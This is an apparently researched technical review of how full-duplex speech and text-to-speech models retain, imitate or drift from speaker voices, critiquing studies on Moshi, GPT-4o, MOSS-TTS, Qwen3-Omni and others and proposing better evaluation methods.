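To copy a voice, a model must retain information about it. Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, tested whether Moshi and SALM-Duplex, another full-duplex model, retain such information, because they were concerned about privacy. They fed recordings of people reading aloud into each model, collected the hidden states, and trained a separate network to decide whether two sets of hidden states came from the same speaker.

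The result is an equal error rate. A system that compares voices can mistake two different people for the same person (a false acceptance) or two recordings of one person for different people (a false rejection). A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of both mistakes are equal. It is 0% for a perfect system and 50% for guessing, so a low rate means that the hidden states reveal a lot about who is speaking.

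The rate was 6.4% for Moshi and 28.5% for SALM-Duplex. The main reason for the gap seems to be the encoder, which turns the user's speech into the model's input. SALM-Duplex's encoder was originally part of a speech recogniser, which has to preserve the words but can lose the voice. When Kuzmin and colleagues built a version of SALM-Duplex with an encoder designed to reconstruct sound, like Moshi's, the rate fell to 11.2%.

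They then repeated the test with anonymised speech. For Moshi and the original SALM-Duplex, a program converted the user's voice to a different one before the model received it. In the rebuilt SALM-Duplex, the encoder made the change. The table shows the equal error rates as percentages.

| Model | User's speech | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Original | 7.3 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
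| Moshi | Anonymised | 42.5 | 37.6 | 35.2 | 36.9 |
| SALM-Duplex, sound-rebuilding encoder | Original | 7.5 | 14.0 | 20.1 | 11.2 |
| SALM-Duplex, sound-rebuilding encoder | Anonymised | 43.8 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| SALM-Duplex, recognition-based encoder | Original | 24.6 | 28.6 | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| SALM-Duplex, recognition-based encoder | Anonymised | 31.5 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 34.6 |

In SALM-Duplex, the speaker becomes harder to identify from layer to layer when the input is the original speech, while in Moshi the speaker is about as easy to identify at the last layer as at the first. This may be because Moshi is trained to predict the user's next audio frame as well as its own, so its last layer still needs information about the user's voice. Kuzmin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

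The user also becomes easier to identify as the conversation goes on. The researchers measured this with linkability, a score that rises when an attacker can more confidently connect recordings of the same person. Without anonymisation, linkability rose sharply within the first few turns, both for Moshi and for SALM-Duplex with the sound-rebuilding encoder. Anonymisation slowed the loss of privacy but did not stop it. On a scale where 1 is full privacy, Moshi's score with anonymised input fell from 0.83 to 0.67 over ten turns, and SALM-Duplex's fell from 0.90 to 0.78.

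Anonymising the input raised Moshi's average time to a first response from 0.50 to 0.72 seconds and made its answers less accurate when compared with reference answers. Anonymisation could still be worthwhile for users who worry about imitation, because a model that never receives someone's real voice can hardly reproduce it. The model might copy the substitute voice instead, but Kuzmin and colleagues did not examine the voices in which the models answered.

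The test used clean read speech, which is probably easier to identify than real conversation with background noise, so the rates may be lower in everyday use. But a stronger attacker than the one the researchers trained might extract more from the same hidden states.

### Information that a model holds but may not use

The study shows that Moshi's hidden states contain the user's identity, but not that this information affects how Moshi sounds. An experiment on speech synthesis shows that finding such information in a model's hidden states can be poor evidence that it affects the output.

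In *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested VoxCPM2, a synthesiser that takes its voice from a reference recording. For each of 60 pairs formed from 30 speakers, they gave the model a recording of one speaker and shifted its hidden states towards those that a recording of the other would produce. The shift changed the voice to the second speaker's in all 60 pairs when applied after the first layer of one of the model's networks, but in none when applied after the last layer, even though a simple classifier could identify the speaker from that last layer with 97.0% accuracy.

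After its last layer, VoxCPM2 passes only the final position in the sequence to the part that makes the sound. The voice could still be read from the positions of the reference recording, but those positions were not passed on, so no later part of the model used them.

The same caution applies to a second synthesiser, dots.tts, for a different reason. Changing the hidden states of its main network disturbed the speech but never produced the intended voice. The voice depended mainly on a speaker embedding that went directly to the part producing the sound. When Zheng and colleagues removed that embedding, similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.849 to 0.006.

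Moshi is less well protected than VoxCPM2 is at its last layer. The user's frame and Moshi's own frame share a step, and the smaller network chooses Moshi's next codes from the same last-layer state that reveals the user's identity. That information could therefore affect Moshi's voice, though the smaller network may have learned to use it only for predicting the user's audio. Testing this would require changing the user's identity in that state and listening for a change in Moshi's voice.

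No published experiment establishes why GPT-4o copied the red teamer's voice. OpenAI has not published a study of the model's hidden states, and the *GPT-4o System Card* does not describe how the model arranges the two sides of a conversation. It does report, consistent with the mixture argument, that testers saw signs that poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety training less reliable. If noise can weaken what GPT-4o learned about refusing requests, it could plausibly also weaken what the model learned about keeping its own voice. However, OpenAI called the testers' evidence anecdotal and did not connect it to the imitation.

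## How often does a model take on the user's voice when this is measured?

Only one team appears to have published a rate of unintended imitation. In a 2024 test of Moshi, Défossez and colleagues found that 1.3% of the model's speech segments were closer to the other speaker's voice than to Moshi's own. Some of those segments were probably misclassified. But the other speaker was synthetic, and nearly all the segments tested began in the first 45 seconds, so the test may not have covered the conditions in which imitation is most likely. OpenAI gave no rate in its system cards for GPT-4o and GPT-Live.

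### The Moshi experiment

Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker. They used a version of WavLM built to recognise speakers to compute a speaker embedding for each segment of speech. For each later segment of Moshi's speech, they checked whether its embedding was more similar to that of Moshi's first segment or the other speaker's first segment in the same conversation. They left out segments that started in the first 15 seconds, because Moshi's first turn was the reference.

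This left 10,382 segments, of which 10,249 (98.7%) were closer to Moshi's own reference and 133 (1.3%) to the other speaker's. The researchers also grouped the segments by starting time to look for drift.

| Start of segment (seconds) | Segments | Closer to Moshi's own reference |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | 2,034 | 98.4% |
| 25–30 | 2,006 | 99.2% |
| 30–35 | 1,998 | 99.1% |
| 35–40 | 2,019 | 99.2% |
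| 40–45 | 1,994 | 99.3% |

They concluded that Moshi's voice does not drift as the conversation goes on. For these 25 seconds, the table supports them.

However, the table's five groups add up to 10,051 segments, 331 fewer than the total. The percentages imply that about 97 of the 133 segments closer to the other speaker are in the table, so about 36 (give or take five, because of rounding) must be among the missing 331. That is about 11% of the missing segments, compared with 1% of those in the table. If the table and the total come from the same data, the missing segments started either between 15 and 20 seconds or after 45, but the paper does not say which. If they started before 20 seconds, the high rate may be a quirk of how conversations open. If they started after 45, Moshi's voice became much less reliable just after the period the table covers.

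### Closer to the user is not the same as sounding like the user

The test depends only on which of two references is nearer. The table below uses invented similarity scores to compare this rule with one that also requires a score of at least 0.50 to count two voices as a match.

| What the model produced | Similarity to assigned voice | Similarity to user | Nearer reference | With a minimum of 0.50 |
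|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal sentence | 0.72 | 0.15 | Assigned voice | Assigned voice |
| A mumbled "yeah" | 0.31 | 0.33 | User | Unclear |
| A sentence in a third voice | 0.28 | 0.10 | Assigned voice | Neither voice |
| An imitation of the user | 0.20 | 0.68 | User | User |

Under the rule used for Moshi, the mumbled "yeah" would count as the user's voice and the third voice would count as Moshi's. Without the underlying scores, nobody can tell how many of the 133 segments resemble the fourth row and how many resemble the second.

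Even a good embedding model makes mistakes, and when the measured rate is this low, mistakes could account for most of it. If WavLM placed 1% of normal Moshi segments closer to the other speaker, it would produce about 104 false cases in 10,382 segments. That would leave only about 29 of the 133 as possible imitations, or 0.3% of all segments. If the error rate were 1.3%, there might have been no imitation at all. Défossez and colleagues did not report an error rate for this material.

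Using Moshi's first segment as the reference could also hide failures. If Moshi had started a conversation in the wrong voice and kept it, every later segment would have matched the first, and the test would have counted the voice as consistent. Comparing the segments with recordings of the actor who supplied Moshi's voice would have caught this.

### Synthetic speakers and short conversations

Moshi can generate both sides of a conversation, and Défossez and colleagues used such simulated dialogues for offline evaluation. If they also used them for this measurement, both voices came from one model. A simulated user is also unlikely to produce the nearly empty messages, such as a cough, that OpenAI linked to some cases of voice imitation.

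Moshi might cope well with such sounds. In its last training stage, the researchers added noise to the user's audio 30% of the time and sometimes mixed in a faint, delayed copy of Moshi's own speech to mimic an echo. But they did not report testing its voice under those conditions.

Kuzmin and colleagues found that Moshi's hidden states reveal more about the user's identity as a conversation goes on. The 45-second limit therefore restricts the test to a period when Moshi has heard relatively little of the voice it might copy.

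The result also does not transfer easily to a product such as ChatGPT, which has several preset voices and, unlike Moshi, may not keep the two speakers in separate streams.

### Did the consistent voice make the difference?

Défossez and colleagues concluded that using one actor's voice for Moshi throughout instruction tuning, its final training stage, guarantees "almost surely" that the model does not speak in another voice.

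That claim is stronger than the test supports. A rate of 1.3% is too high for "almost surely" unless most of the 133 cases are errors by the embedding model. The test also couldn't detect a switch to a third voice, so it provides no evidence that Moshi avoids other voices in general.

The bigger problem is that the paper reports no comparison model trained without the consistent voice. One possible candidate was the version of Moshi from just before instruction tuning. The researchers had trained it on recorded telephone calls from the Fisher collection, picking one of the two callers at random as the main speaker. That version had no fixed voice, but the same test could have shown whether it kept the voice it started with. If it had also scored around 98.7%, the separate streams or a general tendency to continue its own speech would explain the result better than the consistent voice.

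Another useful comparison would be a model that also has a consistent voice but puts both speakers in a single sequence. If that model imitated its users more often than Moshi does, developers could not rely on the consistent voice alone. The claim may well be right, since training on one voice should make other voices less probable, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the effects of the rest of Moshi's design.

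### From segments to conversations

A rate per segment can sound lower than it would feel to a user. Suppose a conversation contains 20 segments of the model's speech, each with an independent 1.3% chance of being closer to the user's voice. The chance of at least one such segment is

1 − (1 − 0.013)²⁰ ≈ 0.23,

or nearly one conversation in four.

The segments are probably not independent, though, because a model that slips into the user's voice tends to stay in it. The embedding model's errors would also cluster by user, because some users sound more like Moshi than others.

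However the cases are spread, a 20-segment conversation contains an average of 20 × 0.013 = 0.26 affected segments. If each affected conversation contained four such segments, 6.5% of conversations would be affected. If all 20 segments were affected in each of those conversations, the share would be 1.3%.

Clustering also makes the estimate less certain. If the 10,382 segments were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1.1% to 1.5%. But if most of the 133 cases came from a few conversations, another 100 hours could give a very different result. *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026), an audit of how well users can control generated voices, handles a similar problem by resampling whole requests, so that repeated outputs for one request do not count as independent evidence. A test of imitation could likewise resample whole conversations.

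### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have measured whether models keep their voices, but mostly by comparing a model with itself. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations of up to ten minutes with each of four models, including Moshi. They scored how similar the model's voice in each later minute was to its voice in the first minute. Moshi's average similarity fell from 0.682 in the second minute to 0.560 in the ninth.

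Moshi's voice therefore seems to change in conversations much longer than those in the 2024 table. The size of the change is uncertain because many conversations broke down before the end. Only 11 of the 90 had enough speech to score in the ninth minute, compared with 67 in the second.

These scores don't show whether Moshi moved towards the user's voice or simply away from its own. Kim and colleagues could use the recordings to find out. They kept the model's audio on a separate channel and gave the simulated user the same synthetic voice throughout, so they would only need to compare each segment with that voice as well.

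*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) also measured speaker similarity, but against the voice prompt the model was supposed to follow. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), a tool for generating spoken training dialogues, compares each utterance with the same speaker's previous one. If a model switched to the user's voice and stayed there, this check would flag only the first utterance after the switch, because the later ones would match each other.

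*Speak Your Mind* (2025) compared models' output with the input voice by having them continue a recording of a person speaking. SpeechGPT always used the same female voice and the basic version of SpiritLM always used the same male one, whoever was in the recording. VAE-GSLM was the only model that fully reproduced different speakers. Because the task was to continue the recording, reproducing the speaker was not a fault, and the results don't show how often models take on a user's voice in conversation. But some models barely passed on the input voice, and a developer could check for this before running a large conversation test.

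Chen also compared Qwen3-Omni's voice after spoken questions with its voice after typed ones. A typed question contains no voice to copy, so any extra resemblance to the user after spoken questions would suggest imitation. The released model kept its voice in both cases. A fine-tuned version drifted towards another voice from its training rather than towards the user's.

Full-duplex benchmarks concentrate on timing and content. Full-Duplex-Bench, on which Roy and colleagues tested PersonaPlex, measures how models handle pauses, interruptions, turn-taking and short signals of attention such as "mm-hmm". *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's third version and recorded human conversations to score when a model starts speaking, interrupts or gives way. Kim and colleagues' survey of such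 benchmarks also lists tests of instruction following, safety and tool use, but none that compares the model's voice with the user's.

*τ-Voice* (2026) comes closest to the right conditions. Its simulated callers cough, sneeze, interrupt and speak over background noise. But the program that plays the caller receives only a transcript of the model's speech, so it would respond the same way if the model answered in the caller's voice.

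OpenAI has probably also held conversations suitable for measuring voice drift. For GPT-Live, it ran human comparisons based on conversations of five to ten minutes. It reported results for overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness, but not whether the voice stayed the same.

### A better test

A better test would start with real speakers, some of whom sound like the model's assigned voice and some of whom don't. Imitation is easier to recognise when the speaker sounds unlike the assigned voice, but the model may slip more easily into a voice similar to the assigned one. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) found similar voices simply by matching each of 220 speakers with the other speaker whose embedding was most similar. These pairs had an average similarity of 0.6.

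With such users, the scoring has to allow for how alike the two voices were from the start. Suppose a segment has a similarity of 0.57 to the user's voice. That is unremarkable if the assigned voice normally scores 0.55 against that user, but if it normally scores 0.10, the model's voice has moved a long way towards the user's. *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion* (2025) makes this kind of correction when it measures how much of the original speaker's voice remains after software has changed it.

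The conversations should last at least ten minutes and include a quiet version as a baseline. Researchers could then add noise, coughs, blank audio and overlapping speech one at a time, keeping the speaker and the assigned voice the same. This would show whether short or inaudible messages cause imitation, which OpenAI's correlation could not show. Testing overlap doesn't have to involve thousands of human calls. Kim and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with GPT-Live-1 playing a user who interrupts, and found that their main results largely held. A test of imitation would still need real voices, but software could control when recordings of them are played.

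The scoring also needs an absolute threshold, and researchers can't use one from another study. *One-Step Voice Conversion by Learning kNN Transport in WavLM Space* (2026) reports that two recordings of the same person score about 0.7 on its WavLM-based system, while *SpeechDialogueFactory*, which uses a different embedding model, treats any score below 0.9 as suspicious. Researchers should choose the threshold using separate recordings and then keep it fixed, as *Beyond Prompt Adherence* does.

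A threshold based only on real recordings might be too strict. In *RVCBench* (2026), several systems built to clone voices reached average similarities of only 0.19 to 0.54. Those scores are not directly comparable with the 0.7, but they suggest that an audible imitation could score well below a second recording of the same person. To find out how many imitations the test misses, the researchers could clone the users' voices and hide the clones among the model's answers.

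The researchers could measure false alarms just as easily by repeating the analysis with the users' reference recordings swapped between conversations. Moshi cannot copy someone it has never heard, so if 1.3% of its segments were still closer to the swapped user's voice, the original 1.3% would be no evidence of imitation. If the rate fell to 0.2%, false alarms would not account for most of the 133 cases, and imitation would be the obvious explanation.

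Human listeners should then hear every flagged segment and a random sample of the others, without knowing which is which. They would compare each segment with the assigned voice and the user's voice, and could answer "neither". Listeners make mistakes with cloned voices too, so the set should include some pairs for which the researchers already know the answer. AI models that process audio might eventually do some of this work. *SpeakerSleuth* (2026) offers a way to test them first. It has 606 dialogues, each in three versions with the same words but different degrees of change in the voice.

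A test needs more conversations to rule out rarer failures. If 90 independent conversations contained no imitation, the true rate could still be as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations with no imitation, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million. Only a company that runs a popular voice assistant is likely to have that many, and it would have to detect imitation automatically.

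## Why does an assigned voice drift when nobody is being copied?

A model's voice can change even when its context contains no user's voice. The clearest examples are text-to-speech systems, which receive no audio from users, yet many of them gradually lose their assigned voice during a long reading. Fine-tuning can cause a different fault, in which a model answers certain questions in another voice it learned in training. Developers who build on commercial models report both gradual and sudden changes, and they usually can't find the cause.

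### How small deviations add up

During training, a speech model predicts each frame from the earlier frames of a real recording, but in use it relies on its own earlier frames. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021) explains that this mismatch, known as exposure bias, lets errors build up along a sequence, and that the later part of generated speech is usually worse than the earlier part.

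Suppose one frame comes out slightly brighter than the assigned voice. The model has learned to continue the voice in its context, so the next frame will probably be slightly bright too, give or take another small error. No single step sounds wrong, but the steps can add up. In a simple model of this process,

dₜ₊₁ = a·dₜ + eₜ,

where d is how far one feature of the voice has moved from where it should be, e is a small random error, and a is the share of the existing deviation that carries over into the next step. Let each step last one second and let the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. The table shows the standard deviation of d for three invented values of a.

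| Carry-over (a) | After one minute | After one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.60 |
| 1.001 | 0.080 | 8.2 |

With a carry-over of 0.98, the voice is pulled back a little at every step, and the deviation levels off. The pull could come from a sample of the assigned voice that stays in the context, or from the model's training on real speakers, whose voices vary from sentence to sentence but return to normal. With a carry-over of 1, nothing pulls the voice back, and at 1.001, each deviation grows over time. The deviations in these last two cases are almost identical after a minute but differ about 14-fold after an hour. Moshi's steady voice over its first 45 seconds is therefore compatible with the decline that Kim and colleagues later measured over nine minutes.

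A low training loss doesn't rule this problem out. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors in generated text accumulated faster than linearly as the text got longer, and that perplexity, a score based on the training loss, did not capture this growth.

*Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found that this has a clear effect in audio, though it is less certain how much it matters for modern text models. The paper's model cleans up noisy speech, and all the quality measures fell considerably when the model worked from its own earlier predictions rather than the correct ones. The gap was larger with acoustic tokens, because the model predicts several of them for each frame and any of them could be wrong. If each token had an independent 2% chance of error, a frame of eight tokens would contain an error 15% of the time, and a frame of 32 tokens 48% of the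 time. The effect on an assistant's voice may be smaller, because many different tokens can continue a voice acceptably, while cleaning up a recording has one correct answer.

### When the decline starts

Researchers usually look for drift by cutting a long recording into short pieces and comparing each with the recording that supplied the voice. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) did this with two-second pieces and found that similarity fell over an utterance in every system tested. It also scored sound quality automatically. In real recordings that score tended to rise after the first piece, so a synthetic voice whose score stays level gets worse relative to a human reader.

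Drift starts at very different times in different systems. In *DiTAR+* (2026), the baseline system's speaker similarity dropped sharply after 15 to 18 seconds and ended at about 0.655. Changing how the system samples its context slowed the drop considerably, which supports the idea that the model's use of its own history contributes to drift. DiTAR generates continuous values rather than the discrete codes that Moshi uses, so drift doesn't depend on discrete codes.

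Limiting the history can make drift worse. *Prosodic Boundary-Aware Streaming Generation for LLM-Based TTS with Streaming Text Input*, a 2026 paper on synthesis from text that arrives bit by bit, includes a baseline that processes long text with a sliding window. The baseline's speaker similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.22 in long speech, although it still got most of the words right. Another baseline kept a growing context and eventually produced garbled speech. The paper attributes the sliding-window baseline's loss of the voice to missing information about sentence boundaries and upcoming text. The paper's own method supplies both and reached a speaker similarity of 0.65 on long speech, so forgetting the earlier audio may not have been the main cause.

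A close match to the reference voice early in an utterance doesn't reliably predict a stable voice later. *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens* (2026) found that strengthening a generation setting called self-consistency guidance could bring the voice closer to the reference near the beginning but also increase the risk of later drift. A small decline in similarity can also be misleading. *SphereVAE* (2026), which compared speech models over 27 seconds, notes that one model declined less only because its similarity was lower to begin with. Tests therefore need to report both how similar the voice is to the reference and how much that similarity changes over time.

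### An hour of speech from MOSS-TTS

The SII-OpenMOSS team ran the longest of these tests on its text-to-speech model MOSS-TTS, which it released in March with the *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026). The model predicts audio tokens at 12.5 frames a second, like Moshi, but with 32 codes per frame. The team had it read Chinese and English texts that took from a few seconds to about an hour to speak.

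For each language, the team sorted the texts into six length groups of ten. The model read every text in two settings, which produced 240 recordings. In the Clone setting, the user's input included the reference recording of the voice. In the Continuation setting, the team placed the reference at the start of the model's own output and added the recording's transcript to the text, as if the model had already spoken the reference and was continuing.

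The team measured the voice by cutting each recording into three-second windows, computing each window's speaker similarity and averaging the results. A speech recogniser supplied the error rates, which count wrong characters in Chinese and wrong words in English. The length ranges are probably in characters, since reading 50,000 English words aloud would take more than five hours.

| Language and text length | Similarity, Clone | Similarity, Continuation | Errors, Clone | Errors, Continuation |
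|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 10–100 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Chinese, 100–500 | 0.656 | 0.660 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Chinese, 500–2,500 | 0.649 | 0.662 | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Chinese, 2,500–5,000 | 0.634 | 0.663 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Chinese, 5,000–10,000 | 0.631 | 0.647 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Chinese, over 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.630 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| English, 50–500 | 0.646 | 0.635 | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| English, 500–2,500 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 3.7% | 4.1% |
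| English, 2,500–12,500 | 0.603 | 0.600 | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| English, 12,500–25,000 | 0.555 | 0.565 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| English, 25,000–50,000 | 0.548 | 0.533 | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| English, over 50,000 | 0.444 | 0.512 | 17.5% | 29.5% |

The team concluded that the main bottleneck in very long speech is cumulative speaker drift rather than word errors. The English results in the Clone setting support this up to 50,000 characters. Similarity fell from 0.646 to 0.548, while the error rate was 4.6% in both the shortest and second-longest groups. In the longest group, however, word accuracy also suffered, with nearly three in ten words wrong in the Continuation setting.

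These averages include the early windows, when the voice was still close to the reference, so they understate how far it had moved by the end. If similarity in the longest English readings had started at 0.65 and fallen in a straight line, an average of 0.444 would mean a final score of about 0.24.

The team also plotted similarity over time. In Chinese, similarity for the longest readings collapsed only near the end in the Clone setting, and stayed close to that of the shorter readings for more than 30 minutes in the Continuation setting. In English, similarity declined earlier in all the groups, and in the Clone setting the longest readings fell below the shorter ones within a few minutes.

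Elapsed time alone can't easily explain that last result. Three minutes into a reading, the model has generated the same amount of audio whether the text lasts ten minutes or an hour, so small errors have had the same time to build up. A very long text in the context might make it harder for the model to use the reference recording. The difference could also be due to chance, since each group had only ten prompts.

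The Continuation setting probably helps because the model treats the reference as its own earlier speech, so the same tendency that carries small errors forward also carries the reference voice forward. On a separate benchmark of short clips, Continuation raised MOSS-TTS's similarity slightly, from 0.693 to 0.709 in English and from 0.762 to 0.770 in Chinese.

In the long English readings, Continuation helped less consistently than the team suggests. The team singled out the two longest groups as the ones where it clearly helped, but the table shows a benefit in the longest group and a lower average than Clone's in the second-longest (0.533 against 0.548). The plotted curves stop once fewer than eight recordings remain, which may explain part of the disagreement.

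MOSS-TTS drifted even though its developers had tried to prevent it. In the last phase of pre-training, they doubled the maximum sequence length to 64,000 tokens and greatly increased the share of long recordings, partly to keep the voice consistent. The test did not include a version trained without this phase, so it doesn't show how much the phase helped.

### Detecting drift within one recording

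Drift is harder to detect automatically than a change of speaker, because there may be no single moment when the voice changes. In *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (April 2026), Huang, Kim and colleagues treated detection as a yes-or-no question about a whole recording. They considered real cases too rare, ambiguous and costly to label, so they made their own examples.

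Their dataset has 128 recordings of 9 to 40 seconds, built from synthetic speech and checked by people. Each of four types has 32 recordings:

- **Same speaker:** three segments in one voice.
- **Same speaker, altered:** one voice with changes such as slightly faster speech or added noise, to test for false alarms.
- **Abrupt change:** at least one of the three segments comes from another speaker.
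- **Gradual change:** one speaker's audio fades out while another's fades in, for example between the third and sixth seconds.

The method divides a recording into three segments, computes an embedding for each, and compares the embeddings of adjacent segments. A language model, such as GPT-4o, then receives the two similarity scores, but not the audio, and is prompted to judge whether the speaker stayed the same.

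Huang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real changes the method finds. GPT-4o scored highest at 90.7%, followed by Claude 4 at 88.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 82.9%, DeepSeek-R1 at 80.0% and Qwen-3 at 72.7%. A simple rule that flagged drift whenever either score fell below 0.90 reached only 61.7%.

The simple rule is a weak baseline because it scored lower than a program that always answered "drift" would. Half of the recordings contain a change, so that program would find every change and be right in half of its alarms, for an F1 score of 66.7%. The paper also lists thresholds between 0.91 and 0.97 for the language models on the same embeddings, so a better-placed fixed threshold might have closed much of the gap. A language model given only two numbers has no information about the voice that a well-chosen rule couldn't also use.

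Huang and colleagues support the use of similarity scores with a bound on the probability of error:

P(error) ≤ 4 exp(−Δ² / 2σ²).

Here Δ is the distance from the threshold to the average score of recordings with drift or of those without, whichever is nearer, and σ is the spread of the scores. The bound is below 1 only when Δ is more than about 1.67σ. The bound also holds only if extreme scores are rare, as they are in a bell curve, and the paper's limit on the variance doesn't guarantee that. In the actual data, the scores of the two kinds of recording overlapped, and some recordings without drift scored as low as 0.77.

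The bigger problem is that halfway through a fade between two people, a listener hears both talking at once, whereas a drifting model produces one voice that has changed. The recordings are also short, and comparing only neighbouring segments can miss slow changes. If an embedding turned by three degrees a minute, always in the same direction, neighbouring minutes would have a similarity of 0.999, but after 20 minutes the similarity to the first minute would be 0.50. Tests of long answers therefore need to compare each segment with a fixed reference, as the SII-OpenMOSS team did.

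### A voice tied to a language

A model can also lose its assigned voice without speaking for long. Chen found an example in November 2026 while teaching Qwen3-Omni the voices of a Chinese speaker and an English speaker, using about 23 minutes of recordings for each. Chen trained a small set of additional weights for the Talker, the part of the model that produces speech, with prompts that asked it to read sentences aloud.

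Chen then asked the model 20 questions in each language, both typed and spoken. It used the correct new voice to answer typed questions in either language and spoken questions in Chinese. But when the questions were spoken in English, the English voice moved towards the Chinese speaker's. Its similarity to the voice in the model's answers to typed questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81. The original Qwen3-Omni kept its preset voice, Aiden, when given the same spoken questions, with a similarity of 0.994, so the added training caused the fault.

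Chen suggests that training tied the voice to the language of the prompt more than to the speaker's ID, the setting meant to select the voice. In the training data, one speaker spoke all the Chinese sentences and the other spoke all the English ones. Language therefore predicted the voice as well as the ID did, and training didn't penalise the model for relying on language.

This explanation seems right but is incomplete. A model that relied only on language would also have answered spoken English questions in the English voice. The model may instead have learned to associate the English speaker with typed English prompts, the only English prompts in this training, and defaulted to the other voice when the prompt was spoken. Chen did not test this directly, but the follow-up experiments show that both the choice of speakers and the kind of prompt matter.

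In these experiments, Chen used up to four speakers per language and repeated each training run three times. Chen now measured similarity against the speakers' real recordings, whose similarity to one another ranged from 0.953 to 0.970.

| Speakers per language | Training | Answers to spoken English questions |
|---|---|---|
| One | Read-aloud prompts | 59 of 60 nearest to the Chinese speaker |
| One woman and one man | Read-aloud prompts | The woman's voice drifts (0.864) |
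| One woman and one man | Half of the samples include spoken turns in the same language | No drift (0.988) |
| Two women and two men | Read-aloud prompts, 200 steps per speaker | Both women's voices drift (0.804 for the original English speaker) |
| Two women and two men | Read-aloud prompts, 400 steps per speaker | No drift (0.983) |

When each language has several speakers, the model can no longer infer the voice from the language, so it has to use the speaker ID. Training four times as long on the original two speakers didn't help and made the words less accurate, with error rates of 15% to 22%.

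Adding spoken turns in the same language as the answer removed the drift when there were one woman and one man per language. With a single speaker per language, it made the drift worse, and the English voice began to drift even after typed questions and when reading aloud. In an earlier attempt, Chen paired spoken turns with answers at random across the two languages, and the English answers then switched between the two voices in every condition.

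Only the women's voices drifted in the runs with both sexes, but sex may not be the reason. Chen had started all the women's voices from the preset Chelsie and all the men's from the preset Ethan. The embedding model could barely distinguish Chelsie from the Chinese speaker, so the English voice might partly have returned to Chelsie rather than moved toward the Chinese speaker's voice.

The model was probably not copying the user. The spoken questions were synthesized in one of the model's preset voices, and the original model did not change its voice when it heard them. Training on more speakers also removed the fault, even though the training data contained no spoken questions.

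The fault Chen calls drift is closer to what this report calls a voice switch. In the one-speaker runs, nearly every answer to a spoken English question was nearest to the wrong speaker, and Chen kept only about the first 20 seconds of each answer, which leaves little time for errors to build up. But the scores are for whole answers, so they don't show whether the voice was wrong from the first word.

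### Reports from deployed products

Developers who use commercial speech models report both kinds of change. In a forum thread titled *Realtime API*, a developer described asking two OpenAI preview models from December 2024 to answer in languages such as Hindi. The developer reported that the pitch changed from one message to the next and also partway through an answer, for instance after the first ten words. Sometimes the voice went from female to male.

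Users have reported similar problems with later models. In the thread *Realtime API 1.5*, a developer said their assistant had a different tone on each call, although the selected voice stayed the same. Another participant had heard a female voice suddenly become more masculine during a conversation, and said the problem also seemed to occur in Realtime 2. The same person noticed that the assistant often went from relaxed to stiff "like a news reader" after a tool call, when the model gets information from other software.

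Some preset voices may be less stable than others. In the thread *Ballad voice inconsistent tone/personality changes in Realtime API (mini)*, developers describe OpenAI's Ballad voice as sometimes warm and sometimes flat, with sudden rises in pitch that could make it sound female. The developer who started the thread found Alloy and Echo more consistent in the same setup. A closing reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, acknowledged problems with inconsistent voices and accents, including after tool calls, and asked for samples. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade to its advanced voice mode* reports that OpenAI had already warned of "unexpected variations in tone and pitch" in an update to ChatGPT's voice mode, and that these were more noticeable with certain voices.

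Developers have reported similar problems with Google's speech synthesis. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview*, one says that the same selected voice can sound like a different speaker from one request to the next, with changes in timbre, pitch and apparent age. That developer used the model through another company's gateway, which could have contributed to the problem. Two others, aroshidze in *Audio Output with Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview TTS is TOTALLY random* and the developer who started *Gemini TTS Voice consistency*, say they chose a male voice and got a female one.

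Random sampling could explain why a voice differs between requests but stays fairly steady within each one. If a model has learned its assigned voice only loosely, the same voice setting can produce many slightly different voices. The first few frames determine which one the model produces, and it then continues in that voice. The next request begins without that audio, so the voice may be different. This would also fit aroshidze's workaround of generating one very long recording and cutting it up.

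An assigned voice can still drift during a long recording. In the thread *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, a developer describes a voice that changes gradually from about the one-minute mark, often sooner, while the volume and sound quality fall. In *Issues with gemini-tts-2.5-pro in AI Studio*, one developer says that recordings of four to five minutes start out natural and gradually turn metallic. Another tried splitting the text into smaller pieces, but the voice then differed between them. Developers may therefore have to choose between drift within a long recording and differences between short ones.

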